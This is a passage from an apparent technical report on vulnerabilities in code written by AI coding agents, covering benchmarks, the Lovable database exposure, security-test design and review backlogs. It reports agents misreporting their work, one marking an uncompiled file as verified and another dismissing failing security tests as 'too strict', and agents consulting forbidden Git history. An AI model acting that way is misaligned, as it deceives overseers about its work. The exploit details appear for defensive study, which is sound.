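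The number of insecure sites can still rise a lot. When a code base has n sites, of which I are insecure, the next site adds 0.09 + 0.49 × I/n insecure sites on average. Repeating that step gives these totals:

| Total sites | Insecure, starting from 0 of 10 | Insecure, starting from 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 12 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 159 | 256 |

Both shares move slowly towards 18%, so a code base that starts badly is still noticeably worse after growing a hundredfold. By the time there are 100 sites, each insecure site among the first ten has led to about two more. Fixing old flaws before handing work to agents is therefore worth more than one would expect from their number alone.

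Adding the general security reminder changes the formula to 0.32f, and the code base that starts with ten insecure sites then ends with about 21 insecure sites in 100 instead of 43. For a code base that starts secure, the formula gives no insecure sites. That is implausibly low, because it is based only on Sol having no failures in 100 runs.

The straight line is the assumption that matters most. It would be right if the agent picked one similar site at random and imitated it. If the agent instead read several sites and followed the majority, new code would be insecure 9% of the time in a mostly secure code base and 58% of the time in a mostly insecure one, so each code base would tend to stay the way it started. The study tested only contexts in which the similar code was all secure or all insecure, so we can't tell from it which description is closer.

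The tasks also came from places where programmers had already made a serious mistake, so an 18% share of such sites does not mean that 18% of a program is vulnerable. Failed builds and timeouts counted as failures, so some of the failures in the 9% and 58% figures may not have involved insecure code. Sol had the largest gap of the five agents. With the smallest gap, 25 points, imitation in the same model raises the long-run share by a third instead of doubling it.

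The model leaves out review, scanning and repair, and nobody has yet followed a real code base through hundreds of agent changes. The idea that copying adds flaws over time is plausible, and there is good evidence for its first step. The model's numbers are only a guide to the size of the effect.

### One template in many live applications

The best-documented case of one flaw in many running applications involves the application builder Lovable. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) is a first-hand account. On 20 March 2025, Palmer was looking at Linkable, a site built with Lovable that turns LinkedIn profiles into websites. He edited a request the page sent from his browser and received the whole table of users, with about 500 email addresses.

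The cause was how Lovable's applications reached their data. In many web applications, the page sends requests to a server, which controls what data the page receives. Lovable's pages instead sent queries straight to a database, often one hosted by the company Supabase, with a key that any visitor could see. Supabase makes this key public on purpose. Row-level security, a set of database rules about which rows each visitor may read or change, is supposed to protect the data. If those rules are missing, a visitor can rewrite the query to request every row.

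Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script to find out whether Linkable was an exception. It opened the home pages of 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase, collected the requests each page sent to outside services, and changed them to ask for all the data. By the next day it had found 303 badly protected endpoints (addresses that answer requests) in 170 of the projects, or 10.3% of them. The exposed data included phone numbers, payment details and keys to other companies' services.

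The script never logged in or went past a home page, so it probably missed many more. It may also have counted a few tables that their owners meant to be public. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, so had a reason to publicise the problem. But a Palantir engineer independently found the same flaw in April 2025 and demonstrated it publicly.

The 170 projects had different owners and stored different data, but they shared a design in which forgetting one set of rules exposes a whole table. About 90% of the showcase projects did not trigger the script, so the design did not make the flaw inevitable.

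Lovable's first response shows why a shared flaw is hard to remove with a shared check. In April 2025, it added a security scan that checked whether database rules existed but not whether they worked. As Palmer explains in the technical advisory *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a rule whose only condition is `true` would pass such a scan but let everyone in. When Palmer retested Linkable in May, the site now had rules that seemed to work for logged-in users, but he could bypass them by removing the login information from a request. He added a record for himself marked as paid, though he had not paid.

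One CVE number covers all of these sites, so a tally of CVEs such as Vibe Security Radar's would count the 170 exposed projects as one case. The advisory lists no fixed version. Each owner has to correct their own database, and many of them probably chose Lovable because they don't write software. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, marks the flaw as disputed because Lovable says each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data. That may be reasonable in a contract, but it relies on customers who may not know that the rules exist.

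Applications made on other platforms also seem to be exposed, so Lovable's design can't be the whole explanation. Futurism's *Open Door Policy* describes research by RedAccess, a security company, into applications made with Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. RedAccess found about 5,000 with almost no security or login, and reported that 40% exposed sensitive data. The article is a less careful source than Palmer's account because it is a news report about a company's own findings.

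A company can recreate this situation on a smaller scale by giving 20 parallel agents the same starter project. The ETH Zurich study does not measure this case, because each run started from a fresh copy of the repository with no other agents working in it.

### The same model in different hands

Two developers who never share code can still get the same flaw from the same model. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested how predictable such flaws are. They collected 1,050 programs from six models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and scanned them with CodeQL and Semgrep. For each model, they made a table linking features a visitor can see, such as a login form or a file upload, to the flaws the scanners usually found in the code behind them.

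The researchers used these tables to predict flaws in new applications from the visible features alone. The predictions included at least one real CodeQL finding in 69.4% of applications, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. With Semgrep, the figures were 72.5% and 20.3%. A few very common findings could have produced this result, so they repeated the test without the three most frequent Semgrep rules. The predictions still did much better than random guesses, at 63.6% against 18.3%.

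A success in this study means one match between a prediction and a scanner finding, which is much less than a successful attack. When the researchers checked a sample of findings by hand, 82% of those from CodeQL and 74% of those from Semgrep were real insecure patterns. The models tested are also several releases old. The study provides good evidence that models have habits, but little evidence of how often those habits let an attacker in.

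Kordonsky and colleagues stress that each model has its own profile of flaws, but one of their tests only partly supports this. When they predicted each application's flaws using the table for a different model, the share of Semgrep findings they predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points, to roughly three quarters of the share predicted with the correct table. Most of the predictable flaws were therefore common to several models. Consistent with this, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 all chose the same unsafe YAML parser. A company that splits its work between two vendors' models can expect only a little protection from shared flaws.

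One reason for the overlap is that models learn from the same public code. *Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) traces a short, insecure JavaScript program that people had been copying long before chatbots. The program serves files from a folder and is open to path traversal. The oldest copy found is from 2010. The code later appeared in a Mozilla community document, in Stack Overflow answers (one on a page with over 758,000 views) and in several programming courses.

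Developers warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but it persisted each time. People who tested the code mostly used a web browser or the command-line tool `curl`. Both remove the `../` parts of an address before sending it, so the attack appeared to fail. An attacker can use software that sends the address unchanged.

The researchers searched GitHub for the pattern, ran the programs they found, and tried to read a planted file from outside the permitted folder. This worked in 1,756 projects. They also asked several chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Copilot, to write a file server, and 76 of the 80 results were vulnerable. When they asked for a secure server, 56 of 80 were still vulnerable. Current models would probably do better on this old mistake. The result matters mainly as an example of how a flaw that ordinary testing misses can spread from public code into models,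 and then into new programs.

Models can also repeat exact values. Invicti, a company that sells security scanners, analysed about 20,000 web applications written by language models and found the secret `supersecretkey` in 1,182 of them. If an application uses that string to sign its login tokens, anyone who guesses it can forge a token for any user. An attacker can learn such a secret by asking the same model to write an application and reading the code.

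Hanqing Zhao, quoted by Georgia Tech, points out that an attacker who finds a pattern in one AI-written code base can scan thousands of repositories for it. Closing the source code does not fully protect an application, because Kordonsky and colleagues' method predicts flaws using only the features visitors can see. Its accuracy levelled off after about 20 sample applications, and model use in the study's main experiment cost $419 in total. An attacker would still have to work out which model built the target and confirm that the predicted flaw is there.

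### Telling a repeated pattern from a single slip

When a scanner raises the same alarm in 30 places, all 30 may be false, because a faulty rule will repeat the same mistake wherever it matches. Someone should confirm one instance with a working exploit before treating the rest as copies.

Several things suggest that a confirmed flaw is part of a pattern:

- The same protective step is missing wherever the code does the same job, for example a permission check that no export feature has.
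- An older file contains nearly the same lines, odd names or comments included, and the agent opened that file before writing.
- The flaw appeared in several services on the same day, or soon after somebody changed an instruction file or starter project.
- Teams with no code in common have the same flaw, and they use the same model or platform.
- The flaw comes back when an agent repeats the task in a new session.

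Repeating the task is the most informative of these, but a few clean results prove little. In Deng and colleagues' repeat runs, the flaw came back about 26% of the time. At that rate, three runs in a row will all be clean about 41% of the time, and ten in a row about 5% of the time. If the flaw returns in at least two of three runs, it is unlikely to be a single slip.

The same experiment can identify the route if the team changes one thing at a time. If the flaw goes away after someone corrects the older file, the agent was probably imitating that file. If it goes away when the instruction file or starter project is removed, the template is the likely source. A flaw that appears in an empty repository with a plain request most likely comes from the model. Testing a second model will show whether switching would help. Each version needs about ten runs, because a flaw that appears a quarter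 of the time can easily be absent from a few runs by chance, making a useless change look like a fix.

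## Testing for attacks that functional tests leave out

Code can compile, pass every test and still be exploitable, because attackers send inputs that the tests never try. A functional test suite checks that a program P gives the right answers to n chosen inputs:

P(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, 2, …, n

Security is a claim about every input an attacker may choose:

P(a) causes nothing in B, for every a in A

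Functional tests check that a program handles a finite set of examples correctly, but the program is insecure if even one input an attacker can send causes an effect the owner forbids, such as a new file on the server or a reply containing another customer's records. Nobody can try every input, because there are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ different files of exactly 1,000 bytes, a number with over 2,400 digits.

Functional tests also check less of what a program does, because they mostly compare its answer with the expected one. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a password check that an agent wrote for the web framework Django. It gave correct answers, but it returned immediately for accounts with no usable password, faster than it did for usernames that did not exist. An attacker could therefore find out which usernames were real by timing the replies.

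Agents usually revise their code until the tests pass, which does little for security. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) includes three programs by Kimi-2.6 that reassemble fragmented network messages. All three passed every test available to the agent, yet 22 of the 25 attacks with conclusive results succeeded. The programs sorted and joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the model's notes on the protocol included the overlap rule. Under a different setup, the same model added an overlap check, and 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

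Revising code can add security flaws. MiniMax-2.5's web programs were open to 25% of attacks when the model had no tests, and to 42% after it had repaired the programs to pass functional tests. The share was 25% in a third setup, so the harm is not inevitable. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) also found that in 52 of 170 cases where an agent's code passed verification but was insecure, the agent had added the vulnerability while repairing something else.

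### The YAML importer, step by step

In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Kimi-K3's configuration importer passed all 14 functional tests but used the default YAML parser, which made it fail all four security tests. Nobody noticed the flaw at any stage until someone attacked the importer.

1. The specification said that each entry in the uploaded archive "is parsed as YAML into a mapping". The default parser and a safe one both do this.
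2. None of the agent's own 33 checks used a file that somebody had built to do harm.
3. The hidden functional tests used ordinary settings files, which have no class tags. Both parsers return the same result for such files, so these tests could not tell them apart.
4. A hidden security test uploaded an entry with the tag `!!java.io.FileWriter` and a file path. Creating a `FileWriter` object also creates the file, so checking afterwards whether the result was a valid mapping would have been too late.

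Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's `SafeConstructor`, which rejects these tags. Their importers passed all 14 functional tests and all four security tests, so the safe choice did not break anything the specification required. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's importer never compiled because it called a method that does not exist. The agent had blamed the failed build on the missing network connection and reported the file as verified.

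### What the Last Secure Code Benchmark measured

Researchers at the National University of Singapore and Alibaba built the benchmark from 150 real vulnerabilities. Of these, 115 have public CVE numbers, and security experts recreated the other 35 from flaws in their companies' Java code.

Each vulnerability yields three tasks of different scope. In a function task (a median of 94 lines), the agent fills in the functions that contained the flaw. In a file task (480 lines), it writes the whole files. In a repository task (2,480 lines), it rebuilds a large part of the program, or all of it if the program is small. The 450 tasks cover seven languages and 24 weakness classes.

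The specifications describe what the code should do and never mention security. An agent running Qwen3.8-Max drafted them without seeing the fix, and another agent removed anything that required the flaw or revealed the fix. Five security experts then checked every clause. A typical task has 11 functional tests and five security tests, all hidden from the coding agent. Each of six models tried every task once, without network access.

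| Model | Code works | Code works and resists the attacks | Works and resists at all three scopes | Works and resists, with a security reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 12.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 8.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 7.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
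| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 2.0% | Not tested |

Even Claude Fable 5, the best model, wrote working code that still had the vulnerability in 297 of the 450 tasks. Someone who accepted its code whenever it passed the functional tests would have shipped the flaw in 72% of those cases. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.6-Sol means little, since it was only two tasks and Fable 5 lost some attempts to Anthropic's content filter. Alibaba's own model helped write the specifications and tests but came third, so there is no obvious sign that this helped it.

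The results differ much more between types of weakness than between models.

| Weakness family | Vulnerabilities | Code works and resists the attacks, all six models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Rebuilding objects from untrusted data | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
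| Server-side request forgery, where an attacker chooses what the server fetches | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

The 0.7% rate for information exposure reflects one success in 144 attempts. The family has only eight vulnerabilities, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it is clearly very low.

The researchers' explanation is that agents add protections that are part of careful coding but miss those that depend on a policy nobody has told them about. One memory-safety task was to write code in libheif, an image library, that follows references from one image to another. Five of the six models checked whether the list of references was empty before reading from it, which a good programmer would do even without thinking about attackers.

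In a task from syft, a tool that lists a program's components, the agent had to define a few settings, including a password. All six models labelled the password like the settings around it. The program then printed the password whenever it printed its configuration, including in reports that its users publish. The correct version differs only in two labels, but getting them right requires recognising that the password must stay out of the output.

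A similar gap affected all six versions of a task from LocalAI, a server for running AI models. When a user supplied the address of a file on the server's disk, the code returned the file's contents, even if the file held the system's list of accounts. The code didn't check that the file was inside the folder for models, and the specification didn't require the file to be there.

Agents' code did not become less secure when they wrote more of the program. GPT-5.6-Sol's combined score rose from 20.0% on function tasks to 30.7% on repository tasks. The benchmark's paper describes these scores as flat or rising for every model, but its figures show DeepSeek-V4-Pro falling from 22.7% to 16.0% because fewer of its programs worked. Among working programs, the secure share rose between the smallest and largest scopes for five models and stayed at about 26–27% for DeepSeek. Code may be less secure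 on smaller tasks because the code around the gap leads the agent to rebuild the original flaw, much like the imitation that Sun and colleagues measured.

Longer runs did not help much either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many turns and secured fewer tasks.

The six models often succeeded on different tasks. The best single model secured 113 of the 450 tasks, while 198 were secured by at least one model, only 19 by all six, and 252 by none. These differences are a reason to have a second model review the code, though reaching 198 would require always knowing which model's answer to keep.

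### The effect of a one-sentence reminder

The researchers repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, using one added sentence to ask the agent to meet the functional requirements and make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities.

The reminder raised the combined score by 21.5 points for GPT-5.6-Sol, 16.9 for GLM-5.3 and 15.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of code that worked changed by about three points at most, so adding the reminder is worthwhile for three of the four models.

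When given a general request for secure code, every model still left more than half of the tasks insecure or broken. The three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialization. Scores for information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest. A general request for secure code does not specify which data is private or which addresses the server may contact.

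### An older benchmark with similar results

SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 186 feature requests from 100 Python projects. Human programmers had once written each of these features with a vulnerability. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest functional score at 57.0%, but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests. The other models in the study were Kimi K2 and two versions of Gemini, and all four models date from 2025.

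*AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer result for the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 84.4% of them and code that was also secure for 21.5%. About 25% of its working solutions were therefore secure, compared with 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The two runs used different harnesses, but models seem to have improved far more at completing the tasks than at doing so securely. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* reports a similar share for GPT-5.6 Sol, with 28% of its working code being secure.

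### Whether these rates apply to ordinary work

Every task in these benchmarks comes from code where someone has already made a serious mistake, so the results don't show that three quarters of ordinary changes are vulnerable. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* also deliberately chose hard cases. It ranked public vulnerabilities by the number of files and lines in the repair and by the size of the repository, then mostly took those with the highest scores.

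A team can roughly convert the benchmark's rate into a rate for all its changes if it knows how often those changes touch such places. If 2% of changes do, and 72% of the working code written there is vulnerable, about 1.4% of all changes have a flaw of this kind. The 2% is only an example, because the benchmark doesn't measure this share. It will be much higher for a team that writes login and upload features than for one that mostly changes page layouts.

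Memorization may also raise the benchmark's rates. The experts audited 20 failed runs per model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the project's published code, including its flaw. Models can't do this when they write a new application, because it has no published version. On the other hand, the security tests check for only one known vulnerability per task, so code that passes may have others.

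Another objection is that the specifications never asked for security. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) separates capability failures, where a model cannot write the protection, from specification failures, where it does not realize that anyone wants it. GPT-5.6-Sol nearly doubled its score in the reminder runs with no change to the model, which suggests that specification failures are common.

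Farinha tested this by giving a coding agent security requirements that a program picked from a manual using only the task description. On 59 tasks from DualGauge, the share whose code passed all security tests rose from 44% to 78%. The number whose code also passed every functional test rose from 12 to 18, a difference that chance could explain.

On BaxBench, a benchmark that attacks complete web backends, the share of working programs that resisted every attack rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21). Most of that increase came from having fewer working programs, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Farinha also wrote the manual and built the tool that delivers it.

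The SusVibes results are less encouraging. Its main runs already included a general security reminder, and when the researchers also told Claude 4 Sonnet which weakness each task would test for, the number of solutions that were both secure and working rose only from 22 to 28 of 186. Newer models probably make better use of such advice, but the experiments are too different to show by how much.

The objection is therefore fair as a criticism of the models, but an attacker can exploit Kimi-K3's importer whether or not the developer asked for a safe one. One remedy is to write down the missing rules and test the code against them.

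### Writing security tests from rules

A team cannot list every attack, but it can list what must never happen. The list starts with who may do what to which data, and each rule then becomes a request that the application must not carry out. For the import feature, it might look like this:

| Rule | Forbidden request | What the test checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only logged-in customers may import settings | Send a valid archive without logging in | The stored settings have not changed |
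| Customers may change only their own settings | Log in as one customer and import into another's account | The other customer's settings have not changed |
| An export never contains passwords | Store a made-up password, then export everything | That password appears nowhere in the file or the logs |
| Uploaded text is only data | Upload an entry with a tag that creates a file | The file does not exist |
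| An import writes only to its own folder | Put `../` in the name of an archive entry | A planted file outside the folder has not changed |
| One upload cannot exhaust the server | Upload a small file whose references expand enormously | The importer refuses it or stops at a fixed limit |

Access rules need a test for every address the application answers, because one missing check can be enough to let an attacker in. A script can get the list of addresses from the web framework and request each one, first without a login and then as a customer who shouldn't have access. In the application from Deng and colleagues' audit where the agent protected new addresses but left 11 older ones open, such a script would have found the open ones.

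Each test should look for the harm itself and accept any safe way of preventing it. Wang and colleagues follow this principle when they have agents generate security tests, which they also use to train coding agents to write safer code. The agent first states an effect that must never occur, then lists the different ways an attacker could cause it, and finally tries each one. In Python, a test for the uploaded tag could be as short as this, if the test and the server share a disk:

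```python
def test_tag_cannot_create_file(client, tmp_path):
    marker = tmp_path / "created-by-attack"
    entry = f'!!java.io.FileWriter ["{marker}"]'
    client.import_archive({"settings.yaml": entry})
    assert not marker.exists()
```

The test passes as long as the file doesn't appear, whether the importer returns an error, skips the entry or stores the tag as harmless text.

Every rule needs to be tested with several attacks that use different entry points and spellings. The benchmark has three importer tests that create a file. Two use tags that begin with `!!`, and the third writes the tag in a longer form that begins with `!<tag:`. A filter that blocked only `!!` would stop the first two and miss the third.

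The next kind of test uses malformed inputs, such as truncated files, missing fields, negative lengths and empty lists. The libheif tests used images that were labelled as composites of other images but referred to none. Only GPT-5.6-Sol's version lacked a check for this, and it crashed on every such file.

Fuzzing tests code with thousands of odd inputs generated by a program. It works well for testing parsers and finding memory-safety flaws, where a crash or hang is easy to notice. It is poor at finding broken access rules, because a reply containing somebody else's data looks like any other successful reply. The fuzzer should have a time limit, and a fixed random seed so that failures can be repeated.

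Before trusting a test, a team should run it on code that has the flaw and on code that does not. A new feature may have no flawed version, but somebody can make one in a throwaway copy by switching back to the default parser or deleting a permission check. The benchmarks use versions of these controls:

| Version of the code | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| With the flaw | Pass | At least one fails |
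| With the flaw fixed | Pass | Pass |
| With the flaw, and the text of the fix added as comments | Pass | At least one fails |
| With the feature removed | Fail | Do not count, even if they pass |

An agent that writes tests after its own code is likely to repeat the same assumptions in them, as Kimi-K3 did with its 33 checks. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) proposes setting the functional and attack tests in advance and hiding them from the coding agent. In its main example, the agent had information about likely weaknesses but still wrote a function that kept line breaks in log messages, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The function gave the right output for ordinary messages, but the attack test exposed the flaw.

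A team that tests agents on its own past vulnerabilities should remove the repository's history first. Wang and colleagues audited 5,174 SusVibes runs. In 16% of them, agents had looked up the original code, mostly in the Git history, although the instructions prohibited it. One model did this in 40% of its runs.

### How security tests go wrong

Some tests check the source text instead of what the program does. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* took many of its cases from an existing collection. The experts found that some of the collection's security tests searched the repaired file for a keyword or an error message, so an agent could pass by adding a comment with the right words and leave the vulnerability in place. They rewrote the tests so that each one attacks the running program, and added the control with the fix pasted in as comments.

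A test can also be written so that only one particular repair passes. Keras, a machine-learning library, once had a flaw that let a downloaded model file run code when someone opened it. The maintainers' test requires an error containing the words "arbitrary code execution". Two agent solutions stopped the attack but failed this test. One refused the file with a different message, and the other loaded it in a restricted way that cannot run code.

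Wang and colleagues measured how common this is by running two sets of tests on 2,450 working solutions. Maintainers wrote one set when they fixed the original flaws, and an agent wrote the other using the method described above. The maintainers' tests wrongly rejected 16.7% of the secure solutions, mostly because they required a detail of the original fix. The agent's tests wrongly rejected 2.8%.

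Both sets caught over 98% of the vulnerable solutions, but this figure is probably too high. Where the two sets agreed, the researchers assumed they were right, so vulnerable code that both missed counted as secure.

Most of the flaws that the maintainers' tests missed got through because the tests tried too few inputs. In one case, the test sent a login token in compact form, which the solution handled safely, but the same token in JSON form still worked as an attack. The agent's tests more often missed flaws because they could not observe them. For example, a test cannot detect a flaw that depends on following a redirect if it replaces the web client with a fake one that does not follow redirects.

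Broken software can pass security tests, since a server that never starts will resist every attack. Each security test therefore needs a matching normal request that succeeds through the same route, and a setup error should count as no result. Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove this problem. In two DualGauge tasks, Farinha found that the judge had read the code and marked every security test as passed, although the code had not run.

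Functional tests sometimes wrongly fail secure code. One BaxBench test registers a user with the password `pass1`, so an application that requires at least eight characters fails it. Another logs in with an extra field that is not in the specification, which a strict application rejects. An agent told only to make the tests pass may remove these protections. In the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the experts found that Kimi-K3 sometimes dismissed security problems that its own tests had revealed, on the grounds that "the test is too strict". When a security rule and a functional test conflict, a person should decide which one to change before the agent continues.

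## Working out whether checking keeps up with writing

When coding agents write software quickly, people fall behind in confirming security findings, reading changes, and writing and installing repairs. A company can buy more computers to run its scanners, so the common claim that agents write software faster than security tools can check it is mostly wrong if taken literally.

Good measurements of scan times are scarce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) leaves automated reviewers out of its waiting times because a bot that replies within seconds would make the wait for a review look that short. A first reply isn't a finished scan, and CodeQL can take far longer on a large project. But scans can run side by side, so even if each one took an hour, nine machines running around the clock could handle 200 changes a day, and 17 could handle 400.

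### The queue in front of the analysts

Every finding needs triage, and a short formula shows when triage falls behind:

findings per day = C × (f × r + p)

backlog growth per day = findings per day − T

C is the number of changes per day, f the number of flaws per change, r the scanner's recall, p the number of false positives per change, and T the number of findings the analysts can clear in a day.

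At a hypothetical company, agents submit 200 changes a day, with an average of 0.05 flaws per change. The scanner has a recall of 0.6 and produces 0.3 false positives per change, so it reports 200 × (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.3) = 66 findings a day. The company's two analysts can clear a total of 36 a day, so the backlog grows by 30 findings a day.

| Changes a day | False positives per change | Findings a day | Real flaws among them | Backlog growth a day | Flaws missed a day |
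|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3 | 66 | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 400 | 0.3 | 132 | 12 | 96 | 8 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 16 | 6 | None | 4 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 32 | 12 | None | 8 |

Doubling the output makes the backlog grow more than three times as fast, because the analysts' capacity stays the same. After 20 working days at the original output, 600 findings are waiting, and a new one at the back of the line will wait about 17 working days. At double the output, 1,920 are waiting and the wait is about 53 working days. Keeping up with double the output would take eight analysts using the same scanner.

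False positives make up 60 of the 66 daily findings. If the analysts take findings in random order, they confirm about 3.3 real flaws a day, even when output doubles, because one finding in 11 is still real. With 0.05 false positives per change, the same two analysts can check every finding at double output and confirm 12 real flaws a day. Theori dropped an even larger share of its raw detections than the 10 in 11 that are false here, partly as duplicates.

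If agents halved their flaws per change, findings would fall only from 66 a day to 63. The code would be much safer, but the analysts' queue would barely shrink, so the length of the queue is a poor guide to the quality of the code.

Low recall, by contrast, makes the queue shorter, because flaws that the scanner misses never enter it. Raising recall from 0.6 to 0.9 would add three findings a day and cut missed flaws from four a day to one. A team that judged its scanner by the backlog alone would count that as a step backwards and would give the best rating to a scanner that reported nothing.

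The formula's weakest assumption is that every finding takes equally long to clear. If a false one takes 20 minutes to dismiss and a real one takes 90 minutes to confirm and assign, two analysts working eight hours each would still clear about 36 findings a day from the original mixture. But the 32 daily findings in the table's last row include 12 real ones and would take 1,480 minutes, when the analysts have 960. The queue would grow after all, and the company would need just over three analysts to keep up. Cutting false positives still helps a great deal, though less than the formula suggests.

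### A queue with few false positives

Project Glasswing shows what happens when a tool finds many real flaws and few false ones. In this programme, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partners use Claude models to search existing software for vulnerabilities. Its results are the best public record of what happens after a machine produces thousands of findings, though they don't measure how many flaws agents write.

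Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the number of possible vulnerabilities found in open-source projects by 22 May. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's counts of reports and patches for the same date. Anthropic (2026) published new totals on 2 November, 164 days later.

| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November | Average added per day |
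|---|---|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 | 3 |

The May and November figures in the top row are only roughly comparable, because May's covers only Claude Mythos Preview and November's includes other models. The gaps between the rows are far too large for that to matter. For every 30 possible vulnerabilities that the models added, maintainers patched about one.

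By November, six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody had already reported the bug or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, so the share that leads to useful work is lower. Still, false positives are a small part of this queue. The queue grows because the firms have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic describes this human triage as the "rate limiting step", and a better scanner can't speed it up.

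All these counts come from Anthropic, and outsiders have had trouble checking them. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data was "fishy" and criticised the company for withholding details. In September, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the company's headline total was 421 patched findings, while its ledger of individual findings showed only 202 as fixed. The exact numbers deserve some caution, but no plausible correction would close the gap between 91 new candidates and three patches a day.

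### What reviewers did when output doubled

He and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on human review. They studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double the number of pull requests each merged per month. The company gave them a year and put no limit on spending for AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

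Among the 564 developers who were active in at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. AI tools probably caused only part of the rise. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using colleagues in the same months as a control, and their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, whatever its cause.

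The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company coped mainly by changing which people or tools did the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval, without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
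| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares understate the change because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and gave roughly twice as many silent approvals.

The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines. If scanner findings rise in proportion to length, the invented company's backlog at double output would grow by about 194 a day instead of 96.

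Waiting times at the company eventually fell because more pull requests skipped written human review, so a manager who watched only overall waiting times would have wrongly thought the problem was solved. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit to merge, and that figure later fell. For pull requests with a written human comment, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

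The company did not undo a larger share of its changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The same findings are much weaker evidence about vulnerabilities, which can easily go unnoticed. The study also covers just one company, which was unusually keen on AI, so its doubling of output is probably near the upper end of what others should expect.

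Open-source projects show similar signs of thinner review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run large AI projects. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI, which suggests that reviewers now pay less attention to all code. AI pull requests were typically about eight percentage points less likely to get a human review. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

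It is less clear whether agents' changes take longer to review. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average. That study suggests that agents may get smaller and better-defined tasks, which He and colleagues partly controlled for by matching changes on size, author and month. A quick merge can also mean that nobody looked closely, so time to merge is a poor measure of whether review is keeping up. The same applies to Kraishan's median waits, which cover only reviewed changes.

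### Reading a million lines

The translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, allows a rough estimate of what it would take for people to read everything agents write. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Claude to translate the whole program from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once and writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the peak. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

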